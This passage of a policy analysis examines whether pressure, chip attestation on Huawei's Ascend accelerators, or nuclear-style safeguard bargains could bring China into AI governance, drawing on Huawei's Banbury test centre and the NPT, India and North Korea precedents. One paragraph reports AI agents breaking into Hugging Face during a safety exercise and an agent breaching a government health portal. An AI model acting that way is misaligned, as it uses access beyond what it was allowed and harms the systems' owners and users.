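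McGuire recommends pressure and a dialogue limited to safety. He argues that conceding would make American security depend on Beijing's goodwill, and that waiting would make it depend on a disaster prompting cooperation. Most of the inducements discussed so far, such as memory and rented chips, are concessions, though a small conditional quota would give China far less than the full access he has in mind.

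His argument fits Aarne and Petrie's model, in which the value of staying out depends on the chance of winning the race without a catastrophe. Suppose a lopsided agreement that puts checks on Chinese chips and leaves the American lead intact is worth 0.3 to Beijing. If Beijing has a 30 percent chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe is the model's 10 percent, staying out is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.41, so Beijing refuses. If pressure cuts its chance of winning to 20 percent, the value of staying out falls to 0.27, and Beijing signs.

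### Does pressure produce agreement or self-reliance?

Chinese critics think pressure makes agreement less likely. Liao Fan, who directs the world economics institute at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wrote that exclusive technology blocs in chips and computing divide supply chains and fragment innovation, according to ChinaTechNews' *Treat AI Like Nukes* (2026). Cai argues that the harder each country pursues security through a technological lead, the less secure both may become. In November 2026 a China Daily editorial accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting AI cooperation while restricting technology exports to China.

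These writers have an interest in looser controls, but their objection has some merit. In the model, pressure works only if it keeps China's chance of winning low. If pressure also pushes Chinese firms to build better chips, and Beijing's estimate of its chances rises to 40 percent, staying out is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.54. Beijing then has more reason to refuse than it did before the pressure began.

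The evidence does not show that pressure alone causes self-reliance, since Beijing rationed the H200 even after Washington had loosened its controls. Controls can also make Beijing want something from Washington, as the request for memory in August 2025 shows. American and Chinese experts wrote in a joint text published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026) that a tough stance has often disrupted normal business, but that governments can also use it to build leverage. The leverage probably comes before self-reliance and fades as Chinese suppliers improve.

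Pressure hasn't stopped the talks either. Washington announced its rule on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, but the Chinese account of the meeting still promised closer cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. This suggests that Beijing wants the talks for their own sake. It doesn't show that Beijing would accept limits under pressure, since nobody has proposed any to it.

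McGuire says an agreement with China would currently be impossible to verify, yet he expects Beijing to comply under pressure because it would fear being caught by superior American AI. He does not explain how a better model would find a hidden data centre or count Huawei's chips. Governance features would supply the missing evidence, but Beijing would have to agree to them first. After the September summit, McGuire judged that its modest results might already be close to the most the relationship allows, though he still thought talks could build some confidence.

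### Slowing down while keeping the controls

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants to keep the American lead, but on 12 September 2026 he called on AI companies to use it to improve their models more slowly. He wants Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Báo Mới.

The two positions are compatible if American companies use their lead as time to slow down or stop. If they are eight months ahead and China keeps its pace, they can stop development for about eight months before China catches up. With a lead of 24 months, they could stop for two years or continue at half speed for four. Beijing would see this plan as a request to cooperate while remaining behind, which helps to explain Guo's reply.

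The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to use their September talks to explore a slower pace of AI development and to define urgent safety concerns together. A slowdown of American laboratories that Beijing could verify would be a valuable offer, and it would not require loosening chip controls. But Amodei cannot make that offer, and Trump has refused to slow down.

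### When fear would change the decision

In the model, greater fear of catastrophe can have the same effect as pressure. If Beijing still sees a 30 percent chance of winning but raises its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 40 percent, staying out is worth 1.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.27, so it accepts the agreement, which is worth 0.3. At that chance of winning, Beijing signs only if it estimates the risk at more than a third.

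This result assumes that the agreement prevents the catastrophe. Checks on Chinese chips alone would reduce the risk very little, since the American side has about 50 times China's computing power. If the risk is the same whether or not Beijing signs, then at a 40 percent risk the agreement is worth 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, compared with 0.27 for staying out. Beijing then refuses at every level of risk, because the risk reduces both values by the same proportion.

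Shared fear of an AI catastrophe therefore cannot persuade Beijing to build governance features into Ascend chips if American chips don't have them. It could help persuade Beijing to accept matching features on both countries' chips, because these would give China some protection from American accidents.

Most publicly known AI incidents have also involved American systems. In 2026 nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal, according to VOA. Chinese state television retold a CNN report that an American military AI system had mistaken a merchant ship for one carrying nuclear material, and that the crew had begun preparing to board. Chinese companies may have had unreported accidents, but the known incidents give Beijing more reason to want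 checks on American systems than on its own.

### Signs that the motive is growing

Speeches are weak evidence, because they cost little. China has expressed interest in global AI governance since at least 2017, by MIRI's count. It means a little more when Chinese companies talk this way, since safety measures could slow them down. Xiao Qian notes that the heads of DeepSeek and the Chinese AI company Z.ai have recently spoken in public about safety evaluation and the prospect of artificial general intelligence. Stronger evidence would be something that Beijing did at a cost to itself:

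- It could report an accident at a Chinese laboratory that Washington had not noticed. That would show that it valued the warning more than the secret.
- It could send technical experts to the dialogue, which by McGuire's account it did not do in Geneva, and keep the sessions going if Congress passes the MATCH Act.
- It could order a Chinese company to stop a training run for safety reasons, without asking for an American concession. A government that accepts this loss at home is more likely to accept a limit in a treaty.
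- It could put the Shenzhen promise on military AI into a signed text that lists the decisions humans must make.
- It could ask to inspect American data centres and offer the same access in China.

A request for inspections would be the clearest sign, because Beijing would be offering access to its own chips for the sake of safety. It would also be the hardest for Washington to respond to, since the Pentagon and Nvidia would have to decide how much access to allow on the American side.

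## Foreign buyers who demand verifiable chips, and Huawei's British test centre

A foreign customer can require checks on Ascend chips in a purchase contract, whereas a foreign government has to negotiate them with Beijing. If enough money depended on the sale, Huawei might add attestation to win it. It did something similar to stay in British telecoms networks, paying from 2010 for a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where staff with British security clearance examined its equipment.

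### What a buyer could put in the contract

A government that keeps tax or police records on Huawei's chips would want to know that nobody had altered the firmware. A bank that rents time on Ascends in someone else's data centre has even more reason to ask, since it never sees the machines and has little to go on except a signed statement from the chip. A tender could work like this:

1. Huawei gives every chip its own private key and hands over the list of matching public keys on delivery.
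2. A laboratory that the buyer trusts reviews the firmware's source code and records the measurement that the approved version should produce.
3. Each chip signs its measurement when a server starts, and the buyer sends no work to a chip that gives the wrong answer.
4. The buyer holds back part of the price until every chip has answered correctly.

Technical standards already cover much of this. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's protocols, published a general architecture for remote attestation in 2023. These standards describe how a device proves what it is running, but they don't oblige anyone to buy devices that can. But large customers have pushed for such functions. Google and Microsoft, which buy accelerators in huge numbers, started the open-source Caliptra design with AMD and Nvidia in 2022. There is no public sign that a buyer or regulator has asked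 Huawei for attestation on Ascend chips.

In a 2024 paper, *Ascend-CC*, Aritra Dhar and other Huawei researchers described a way to run encrypted models on an Ascend processor and attest to the work it does, without trusting the server around it. They tested it on Meta's Llama models and reported little loss of speed. The system was a research prototype, so the paper does not show that the chips Huawei sells can do the same.

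A buyer's check also differs from a treaty verifier's because the buyer owns the chip and wants protection from outsiders, including Huawei, while the verifier has to guard against the owner. The same key and signing circuit could serve both purposes, but a buyer has no reason to pay for an enclosure that resists its own engineers. Attestation built for customers would therefore probably be too weak for a treaty, although it would save Huawei part of the design work.

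### Who wants Ascend chips abroad

Huawei has spent more than a year looking for foreign customers for its AI chips. In 2025 it offered only about 2,000 chips to customers in Southeast Asia and the Gulf states, and not its best ones, because 910Cs were in short supply, according to Stan (2026) in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*. None of those offers led to a completed deal. In June 2026 the head of its cloud business in Latin America said the company was considering deploying Ascend chips there too, according to Patrick (2026) in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*.

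The most detailed offer so far went to Egypt in August 2026. Huawei proposed 1,408 Ascend 950-series chips for training models and another 600, either from the same series or older 910Bs, for running them. It promised to finish within 12 months. Stan estimates that the whole order would match a few hundred top Nvidia processors. Washington responded by trying to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. A month later, there was no public record that the companies had agreed or that Egypt had received a formal American offer, according to elDiarioAR's *El frente secreto de la IA*. Egypt was also talking to American data-centre developers.

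Malaysia could become a much larger customer. In September its government was leaning towards Huawei's 910C for a sovereign AI project worth RM2 billion ($494 million), according to The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*. That would have been the first known case of a foreign government officially choosing Chinese accelerators over American ones. On 18 November Malaysia and the United States announced they would cooperate on the same project, with $50 million in American support. The Business Times' *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development* reports that Malaysia will still decide the design and procurement, so it may yet choose Huawei.

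Huawei has played down exports. Eric Xu, its rotating chairman, said in September that the company had no plan for a full international expansion because it could not meet demand even in China. He added that it supplied limited volumes to "some countries where demand is particularly strong", which he did not name, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. This is hard to reconcile with the reports that nobody had confirmed an export, unless the customers are private companies or the deals are not public.

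The Egyptian and Malaysian projects have very different buyers. Malaysia wants its data to stay in the country, under its own law and control. Attestation could help by showing whether Huawei or anyone else had changed the firmware. Egypt's tender is for military and surveillance data centres, according to Choi's Korean report *중화웨이, 이집트에 최첨단 AI 칩 2천개 공급 제안*. Huawei and its partner in the bid, iFlytek, a Chinese company under American sanctions, offered systems to recognise people and vehicles using Egypt's population database. Such a buyer might well want proof that nobody in China could see into its systems, but it is unlikely to share that proof with an international verifier.

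### How the Banbury centre worked

Huawei became a major supplier to British networks in 2005, when the telecoms company BT chose it for a nationwide upgrade. Officials worried that a Chinese supplier might leave a way into the network, and in November 2010 Huawei opened its Cyber Security Evaluation Centre under an agreement with the British government.

Unusually, Huawei owned and paid for the centre and employed its few dozen staff, while GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, guided their work. The staff, who needed the highest level of British security clearance, examined source code and equipment and reported flaws to Huawei and to British network operators.

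In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei's own employees were checking Huawei. The government kept the centre but gave GCHQ a leading part in choosing its senior staff. In 2014 it also set up an oversight board, chaired by a GCHQ official, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair and members from government departments and network operators. Outside auditors checked each year that the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters, and the board reported to the national security adviser. GCHQ's new National Cyber Security Centre took over the government's part of the work in 2016.

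### What the board found in 2018 and 2019

The board's early reports were favourable, but in July 2018 it said it could give "only limited assurance" that the centre had contained the risks to national security. It had two main reasons.

One was that the centre could not match the code it read to the code in the networks. Programmers write source code, and a build process turns it into the binary file that a machine runs. To confirm that a binary comes from a particular source, an inspector rebuilds the source and compares the result with the binary. This works only if the process gives the same result every time, and Huawei's was too complicated and poorly controlled for that. The centre could therefore review a program thoroughly without knowing whether British equipment was running it.

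The other was old software from outside suppliers. Some Huawei equipment depended on an operating system whose maker was due to stop supporting it in 2020, although the equipment would stay in use for longer.

By March 2019 the board had seen no material progress, and it described new problems. The centre had reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators during 2018. In one version of a mobile base station's software, it found 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions. An engineer who repairs a flaw in one copy can easily miss the same flaw in the others. Huawei had promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but the board had seen nothing that gave it confidence in the plan. The National Cyber Security Centre blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not think the Chinese state had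 caused them.

The source-code problem would affect Ascend chips directly. Attestation can prove that a chip runs a particular firmware file, but if nobody can rebuild that file from reviewed source code, nobody has fully checked it. A buyer would therefore need repeatable builds as well as signing keys, and the Banbury engineers could not get repeatable builds from Huawei in the years the board described.

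### Why Britain removed Huawei

In January 2020, after both reports had been published, the British government decided to keep Huawei out of the sensitive core of 5G networks but to allow it up to 35 percent of the rest. The findings alone therefore did not shut Huawei out of the British market.

In May 2020 the US Commerce Department barred foreign factories from using American technology to make chips for Huawei, which meant the company would have to redesign its equipment around other components. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that it could therefore no longer be confident of managing the security of future Huawei equipment. On 14 July the British government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. It expected this to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

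Politics also influenced the decision, as the Trump administration had spent more than a year pressing London to exclude Huawei and many Conservative MPs agreed. The government might have found another reason without the sanctions. Huawei offered the Australian government access to source code in 2012, before Banbury had produced its long record of defects, and Australia still shut the company out of its 5G networks in 2018.

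Huawei's British test centre supports part of the case for demanding verifiable chips. Huawei let foreign security officials examine its source code for a decade, at its own expense, and Beijing did not stop it. It kept offering such access afterwards, and in 2019 it opened a centre in Brussels where customers could examine its code. The arrangement also gave Huawei ten years in the British market, which it might otherwise have lost much sooner.

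Huawei's openness to inspection in Britain led to embarrassing public reports and did not protect it from a political decision made largely in Washington. Its executives would probably ask what they would gain from adding attestation to Ascend chips, since Britain ordered the removal of Huawei's 5G equipment after ten years of inspections in Banbury.

A new centre would also face a Chinese rule that did not exist in 2010. Since September 2021, companies that sell network products in China have had to report vulnerabilities to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. If a laboratory in Kuala Lumpur found a flaw in Ascend firmware and told Huawei, the Chinese government might learn of it before Huawei had repaired Malaysia's chips.

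### How much foreign demand it would take

Britain also had more leverage than Malaysia has now. Huawei was not short of base stations in 2010, so every British order added to its sales. Now, each Ascend chip it exports is one it cannot sell in China. It expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI processors in 2026, based on orders from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

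Egypt's order is for 2,008 chips, and Malaysia could buy about 25,000 if it spent its whole budget on chips at $20,000 each. Together that is less than 2 percent of the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects for 2026.

Suppose foreign buyers refused to buy any Ascends unless Huawei put the features on every chip, including those it sells in China. Huawei would gain by agreeing if

s × g > c

where s is the share of its chips that it exports, g is the extra profit on each exported chip and c is the cost of the features per chip, both as a share of the price. While chips are scarce, g is only the premium that a foreigner pays above the Chinese price, perhaps 20 percent. Once Huawei has spare capacity, g is the whole profit on an additional sale, perhaps 50 percent.

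| Profit on each exported chip | Exports needed if features cost 5 percent | Exports needed if features cost 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent (chips scarce) | 25 percent of output, or 375,000 chips | 50 percent, or 750,000 chips |
| 50 percent (spare capacity) | 10 percent, or 150,000 chips | 20 percent, or 300,000 chips |

Even the lowest figure is more than five times the Egyptian and Malaysian orders combined. The premium and profit rates are guesses, and Chinese banks might also pay something for attestation, which would lower the threshold. But foreign demand would have to grow many times over before the revenue could cover the cost of features on the chips sold in China.

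Power consumption and American export rules limit that growth. Ascend chips use much more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work. Geopolitical Monitor says Beijing can tolerate this because it mainly wants a domestic supply, but a foreign buyer who can get Nvidia chips has no such reason to accept it. Washington also warned in 2025 that using the 910C anywhere could violate American export rules, and attestation would not remove that risk.

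Huawei may also gain some customers because of American policy. An adviser quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* says the November 2026 export rule affects state AI projects, among others, and expects months of delay for companies with Chinese links. A government in a hurry could find Huawei's promise of 12 months attractive.

### An export version and a home version

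Huawei could avoid the cost of fitting every chip by making two versions. Chipmakers do this routinely, as Nvidia did with the H20.

A separate chip for export would make little sense at today's volumes. If it cost $50 million to design and test, that would add almost $25,000 to the cost of each chip in Egypt's order, more than the assumed price of the chip itself. Spread over 100,000 chips, it would add $500 each. Huawei would more likely put the circuit in every Ascend and switch it on only for customers abroad. It could add the circuit in a new generation, since it intends to launch one every year, with the Ascend 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*. Because chips take a long time to design, the 980 is probably the first that a demand made now could change.

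Huawei could disable the feature permanently on chips for the home market by burning out a fuse in each one at the factory. If it instead installed a private key in every chip and left the function off in firmware, an update could turn it on if governments later agreed to do so. Chinese regulators might object to a dormant reporting function, as they did to the ones they suspected in the H20, though Huawei would control this one.

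If foreign buyers ever insist on verifiable chips, I think Huawei would most likely make two versions, one with the checks for export and one without them for China. It could sell both openly, and no customer would have grounds to complain. But an international verifier would gain little, because the checks would cover chips in Malaysian and Egyptian data centres and miss the far larger number in China. The main benefit would be that Huawei had built and tested attestation, and outsiders had tried to break it, before any government asked for it in a treaty.

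Customers of Huawei's cloud are a partial exception. Tom's Hardware suggests that Huawei could rent its processors to universities and researchers to spread CANN, its alternative to Nvidia's CUDA software. If foreign customers rented chips located in China and demanded attestation, Huawei would have to enable it on those chips, but they would still be a small, carefully chosen share of the total.

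### Access to foreign markets as an American offer

To link the export and domestic versions, Washington could promise not to penalise anyone for using Ascend chips if Huawei put agreed features on all its chips, at home and abroad.

The offer would be worth little today, because Huawei has few chips to spare. It would become more valuable as production grows, whereas imported memory becomes less valuable as Chinese suppliers improve. SMIC is trying to raise its output of 7- and 5-nanometre wafers fivefold in two years, to 100,000 a month, according to Tom's Hardware. If SMIC comes close to that target, Huawei may be looking for foreign customers by the time a chip with governance features is ready.

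Washington could do its part without Congress, since the Commerce Department issued the warning about Ascends. It could also restore the warning if Huawei cheated. Foreign buyers would then keep the chips they already had but risk penalties for using them, so they might hesitate to buy in the first place. Huawei would also have doubts, because an American rule ended its arrangement in Britain.

Washington would also have to want the deal. It is promoting American AI hardware abroad so that China does not dominate data centres as it did telecoms. To offer the deal, it would have to approve Huawei's chips for the same governments to which it is now trying to sell Nvidia's.

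## Civil nuclear cooperation in exchange for safeguards

The United States has already sold China nuclear technology on condition of outside checks. Under civil nuclear agreements, a supplier provides reactors and fuel, and the recipient lets others confirm that it uses them only for peaceful purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does most of the checking through safeguards, the accounting and inspections used to determine whether a country has diverted nuclear material to weapons. In a similar agreement on chips, high-bandwidth memory would correspond to reactor fuel, because factories use it up, and lithography machines would correspond to reactors.

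### From Atoms for Peace to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The bargain began with a speech at the United Nations. *Atoms for Peace* (Eisenhower, 1953) proposed that the United States, the Soviet Union and other governments give some of their uranium and fissile material to an international agency, which would distribute it for medicine, farming and above all electricity. Eisenhower expected the first contributions to be small but thought the plan could start without first getting everyone to accept a system of worldwide inspection.

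The IAEA opened in 1957, but the shared stockpile stayed small. Governments mostly supplied nuclear technology to one another directly, at first with weak checks. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States sold India the heavy water to run it. India promised to use both peacefully but did not have to admit inspectors. It extracted plutonium from the reactor's fuel and in 1974 set off a nuclear explosion, which it called peaceful. A chip agreement that banned "military use" without defining it would leave the same loophole.

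Governments had agreed on stricter rules in 1968, but India never signed them. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text on the UN disarmament office's website, contains both halves of the bargain:

- Under Article III, countries without nuclear weapons accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. Other members may not export nuclear material or specialised equipment to them unless safeguards cover the material.
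- Article IV gives every member the right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge.

Article III also requires that safeguards not hamper a country's economic development. Beijing would surely want a similar clause for chips. Any member can leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

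The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state if it exploded a nuclear device before 1967. China did so in 1964, so Article III does not oblige it to accept any inspections.

### What American law asks of a buyer

The United States adds its own conditions. Before American companies can export reactors or fuel to a country, the two governments need an agreement under Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) lists nine conditions that such an agreement must meet. The U.S. Code exempts agreements with nuclear-weapon states from two of them. The table shows the conditions that matter most for a comparison with chips.

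| Condition in Section 123 | Binds China? | Possible counterpart for chips |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on everything supplied, for as long as the buyer has it, even if the agreement ends | Yes | Chips made with imported memory keep answering checks after the supply stops |
| IAEA safeguards on all the buyer's peaceful nuclear activities | No | Features on every Chinese accelerator |
| No use in nuclear explosives or for any other military purpose | Yes | No military use of chips made with imported parts |
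| The United States may demand its supplies back if the buyer tests a device or ends IAEA safeguards | No | Return of memory or machines |
| No transfer to anyone else without American consent | Yes | No resale without consent |
| No enrichment or reprocessing of the material without American consent | Yes | No stripping of memory from finished chips |

Enrichment raises the share of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel. Either can produce material for a bomb, so the US government wants a say in both.

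American nuclear law requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities, not only on what they import from the United States. China is exempt because it already had the bomb when Congress wrote the rule in 1978. Full coverage is the condition a chip deal would need most, since a rule that applied only to accelerators with imported memory would leave other Chinese accelerators unchecked.

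If a buyer materially violates its agreement, the United States must stop nuclear exports to it. The president can waive the cutoff to protect American security or non-proliferation aims, unless Congress overrides the waiver within 60 days. Congress gets 90 days to review each new agreement before it takes effect. To block an ordinary agreement, Congress must pass a bill, which the president can veto. An agreement that the president exempts from any of the nine conditions takes effect only if Congress approves it by law.

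### China waited almost 13 years

Negotiations with China began in 1981. Beijing saw the American right to approve reprocessing and enrichment as an infringement of its sovereignty, and governance features in chips would raise the same objection. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2015), China eventually accepted this right, and Washington promised not to use it to hold back China's nuclear industry out of commercial rivalry. Chinese officials who suspect that chip controls are meant to protect Nvidia might ask for the same promise.

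The two governments signed the agreement in July 1985, but Congress delayed it.

| Year | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Joins the IAEA and says it will ask its own customers to accept safeguards | Initials the agreement during President Reagan's visit |
| 1985 | Signs the agreement | Signs it, but Congress requires the president to certify China's non-proliferation record first |
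| 1989–90 | Puts some civil sites under IAEA safeguards | Suspends nuclear cooperation after the Tiananmen crackdown |
| 1992 | Joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty | |
| 1996–97 | Promises not to help plants without safeguards, tightens export rules, and cancels a uranium plant for Iran | Considers making the certification the centrepiece of a 1997 summit |
| 1998 | | President Clinton certifies China's record, and the agreement takes effect in March |

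The agreement was probably only one reason for China's restraint. France joined the treaty in the same year as China, so both may have been responding to the end of the Cold War. The Iranian plant is better evidence of the agreement's influence. China gave up that sale in return for access to a technology it wanted, cancelling it while American officials were deciding whether to certify China's record.

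China did not keep every promise. In 2004 it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common rules for nuclear exports, and it later agreed to build more reactors in Pakistan. This apparently broke the group's rules, because Pakistan does not have safeguards on all its facilities. The United States still cooperated with China, and in 2015 the two governments replaced their nuclear cooperation agreement with one that runs until 2045.

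The Congressional Research Service thought China was unlikely to use plutonium from American-supplied reactors in weapons, partly because it already had about 1.8 tonnes of military plutonium. It also expected China's nuclear arsenal to grow little. China had about 250 warheads at the time, but the Pentagon estimated that it had more than 600 by mid-2024. There is no public evidence that China used American-supplied material in the new warheads. The agreement kept the civil reactors separate from the military programme but did not limit that programme.

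China's experience also shows how a buyer becomes independent. In 2007 the American firm Westinghouse agreed to sell China four AP1000 reactors for $8 billion and to transfer the technology. By 2015 China had designed a larger version that it could export, though it had to either let Westinghouse take part or pay the firm for the technology. Some American officials worried that the AP1000's sealed pumps would help China build quieter submarines. In a chip deal, the training that foreign engineers provide with lithography machines would carry a similar risk.

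A 13-year delay would be harder to accept for chips than for nuclear reactors. Reactors were still worth buying after 13 years, but imported memory could lose most of its value in two or three years as Chinese suppliers improve, so the United States could not ask China for a decade of good behaviour before the first delivery.

### India kept its military reactors outside

India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States stopped nuclear exports to it within a few years of its 1974 nuclear test. *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (Kerr 2012) describes the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a direct American response to that test. On 18 July 2005, President Bush promised to seek full civil nuclear cooperation with India (Squassoni 2006, *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation With India*).

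India had to separate its civil and military facilities. It offered 14 reactors for safeguards, including those already covered, and kept eight outside. According to *U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Cooperation Initiative*, a 2008 U.S. government statement republished by Scoop, a reactor must remain under safeguards until India and the IAEA jointly decide that it is no longer usable for nuclear work. The statement also rules out U.S. cooperation with any facility that lacks safeguards.

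The United States had to change its own rules first. Congress exempted India from some of Section 123's requirements in 2006, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to an exception in September 2008. The agreement with India took effect that December and lasts 40 years. It lets India reprocess American-supplied fuel, but only in a new national plant under safeguards. A further agreement in 2010 gave American officials the right to inspect the physical security of such plants.

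Critics objected that imported uranium would free India's own uranium for bombs. Suppose India mines 300 tonnes a year, its 14 civil reactors need 250 and its eight others need 150. Without imports, India is 100 tonnes short and can spare uranium for weapons only by running its reactors less. If imports supply all 14 civil reactors, the other eight use 150 tonnes of India's own uranium, leaving 150 for weapons. India could do this without diverting any imported uranium, just as Huawei could use foreign memory in verified chips and save Chinese memory for unverified ones.

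India gained recognition as a nuclear trading partner and access to foreign uranium when its reactors were short of fuel. American companies gained much less, because a 2010 Indian law exposed suppliers to claims after an accident, which kept them from building reactors there for years. India has continued to enlarge its arsenal, although nobody can say how much smaller it would be without the deal.

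Beijing may find India's deal the more attractive model, because it left the military programme alone and gave the Indian government a say over which sites were civil. But the deal is a weak model for Washington if an AI agreement is meant to limit what the Chinese government can train.

### North Korea and the Agreed Framework

In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva. North Korea was running a small reactor at Yongbyon that produced plutonium, and it was building two larger ones. The deal had these main terms:

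1. North Korea would freeze the reactors and its reprocessing plant, and IAEA inspectors would watch them.
2. An American-led consortium would build two light-water reactors, which are less suitable for making weapons, with 2003 as the target date.
3. Until the first was ready, North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year.
4. North Korea would accept full safeguards only when much of the construction was finished, before the consortium delivered the key nuclear parts. It would then dismantle its old plants.

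Both sides fell behind on their commitments or cheated. Republicans, who won control of Congress a few weeks after the signing, were reluctant to fund the deal, and oil deliveries were often late. The consortium did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002. Two months later, American officials said North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium-enrichment programme. North Korea later denied having made the admission.

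The consortium stopped supplying oil, and in December 2002 North Korea removed the seals and cameras at Yongbyon and expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It claimed it had to give only one more day's notice, because in 1993 it had suspended an earlier withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ended. It tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

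Supporters point out that the freeze at Yongbyon held for eight years. Without it, North Korea's reactors could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs. The inspectors at Yongbyon did their job, but they had no right to search the country for an enrichment plant. If a chip agreement covered only Huawei's and SMIC's known plants, verifiers would likewise have no right to search for a hidden factory or an undeclared stockpile.

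The freeze was also easy to undo, because the plants were still standing. A governance feature on Huawei's Ascend chips would be similarly easy to undo if firmware could turn it off. A feature built into the circuit would last longer, although Huawei could still leave it out of the next model.

The consortium spent more than $1 billion on reactors that never produced electricity. North Korea got no usable reactors after breaching the deal, but construction had been so slow that it had little left to lose by 2002. A chip deal would work better if Beijing received something valuable every few months instead of most of the reward at the end.

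### Sites that nuclear-weapon states open voluntarily

During negotiations over the Non-Proliferation Treaty, West Germany, Japan and other countries without nuclear weapons complained that inspections would impose costs on their industries and expose their commercial secrets, while their American competitors would be exempt. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to put American nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards too, except those with direct national-security significance. The other four nuclear-weapon states later made offers of their own.

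China's safeguards agreement took effect in 1989. It gives the IAEA the right to inspect nuclear material at facilities on a list that China provides, and China chooses which facilities to include. An additional protocol that took effect in 2002 requires China to report more information. The IAEA inspects only a few of the sites listed by the five nuclear-weapon states, because it spends its limited budget mainly on countries that might be trying to build a first bomb.

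China's nuclear safeguards arrangement closely resembles what Beijing might accept for AI. China could list the data centres of Alibaba, Tencent and other companies, let verifiers choose some of them to check, and keep its military sites off the list. Beijing has accepted a similar arrangement for its nuclear facilities for more than three decades, so it would struggle to argue that the principle violates its sovereignty.

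Unlisted sites would matter more for AI, though. Inspections at Chinese power stations were never meant to limit China's arsenal, which the treaty accepted, but an agreement that limits AI training has to cover the government itself. Suppose Beijing omitted data centres with 300,000 of the 1.5 million Ascends expected this year. If those chips performed like the 910C, they would equal 180,000 H100s. A forbidden training run could go on at the unlisted sites even if inspectors found nothing wrong at the listed ones.

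Verifiers could reduce the problem by counting every chip at the packaging plant and subtracting those registered at listed data centres. The difference would be the number of unlisted chips. Beijing would reveal the size of its military computing capacity, but not where the chips were or what they did. The two governments could then limit the unlisted share. A 5 percent limit would allow 75,000 unlisted chips a year, or 45,000 H100-equivalents, which would still be a concern if Beijing put them all in one network.

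A chip agreement would also need consequences for refusing an inspection. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, governments can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a substantive violation. But a nuclear-weapon state can take a site off its voluntary list without breaking any rule. A chip agreement could let Beijing choose its list at the start but treat any later removal as a breach.

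### Did civil help slow or speed weapons programmes?

Political scientists disagree about whether the exchange of civil technology for safeguards worked. Matthew Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 for *Spreading Temptation* (2009). In a year-by-year comparison that controlled for other influences such as security threats, countries that received civil help were more likely than others to start weapons programmes, especially if they were also in military disputes. He argues that civil projects train scientists and provide equipment, which makes a bomb look cheaper and more feasible to leaders who later feel threatened.

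Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) looked only at sensitive nuclear assistance, a narrower category that covers help with weapon design, transfers of large amounts of weapons-grade material, and help building enrichment or reprocessing plants. States that received it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. China's help for Pakistan in the early 1980s is an example.

In a 2010 exchange in *International Security*, Christoph Bluth and others questioned whether Fuhrmann's correlation shows that civil nuclear cooperation causes proliferation. A government that already wants a bomb may seek civil help as cover, in which case its motive explains both the help and the weapons programme. Weapons programmes are also rare. If, for example, 3 in 100 countries without help started one and 9 in 100 with help did, help would triple the risk, but 91 in 100 recipients would still not start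 one.

Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Miller accepts that such programmes add technical skill, but argues that they also attract foreign intelligence services' attention and leave a country more exposed to sanctions because it depends on foreign fuel and parts.

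Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found in 2014 that countries that received IAEA technical assistance with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The agency that inspects for weapons work may therefore also have spread some of the skills that work requires.

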